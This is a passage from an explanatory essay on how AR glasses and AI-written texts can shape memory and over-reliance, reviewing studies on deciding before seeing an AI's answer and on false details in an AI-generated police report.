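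The estimates that changed moved, on average, about 95 percent as far as they should have under the formula. That figure excludes everyone who ignored the evidence, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly.

The experiment gave people feedback after every decision, which wearable devices rarely do. The man in the corridor learns that his glasses were wrong only if the woman says she isn't Ingrid. If she is too polite to correct him, he may think the glasses identified her correctly.

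### Deciding before seeing the answer

Ventura and colleagues also review work on asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Doing so reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance, even when the AI explained its answers. This result fits Liu and colleagues' coffee machine experiment, in which, with the map, most people said they usually chose for themselves first, and over-reliance was lower.

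AR glasses could do something similar by waiting two seconds before showing a name. The wearer could try to recognise the person first, and if he failed, he might later remember the failure as well as the name. The delay could therefore also help him remember that the name came from the glasses, much as writing down an answer before searching made Ward's participants less likely to overestimate their own knowledge. A delay won't work for every device, because a driver approaching a junction may not have two seconds to spare, and a hearing aid has to process speech within a few hundredths of a second.

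### Errors in an AI-written police report

The experiment closest to a full test of memory safeguards used text. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated police report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

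The false details made people's memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report and having them watch police body-camera footage. They describe both as "largely effective" in the journal article, but a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection partial. The two descriptions are compatible if the safeguards removed much but not all of the harm.

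Participants could check for errors because they had read an accurate account the day before. A wearer who has only the glasses' version of a conversation could check just as carefully and find none. The experiment also doesn't show that AI reports distort memory more than human reports with the same errors.

Human reports can mislead people even when they also see footage. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, showed people body-camera footage, a misleading report by an officer, or both. The report misled people even when the footage didn't support it, according to Discover Magazine's *Even with police body cam footage, witnesses can be misled*. Footage helped more in the later experiment, which Strange also worked on, but it isn't clear why, because the two experiments used different incidents and procedures.

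Watching a recording can also change what people remember. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* argues that police departments should limit officers' access to their own footage, because unrestricted viewing makes their reports less useful as independent evidence. Glasses that record the day would create the same problem. A wearer who needs to give evidence about a meeting should write down what he remembers before he opens the recording, and note which names he thinks the glasses supplied.
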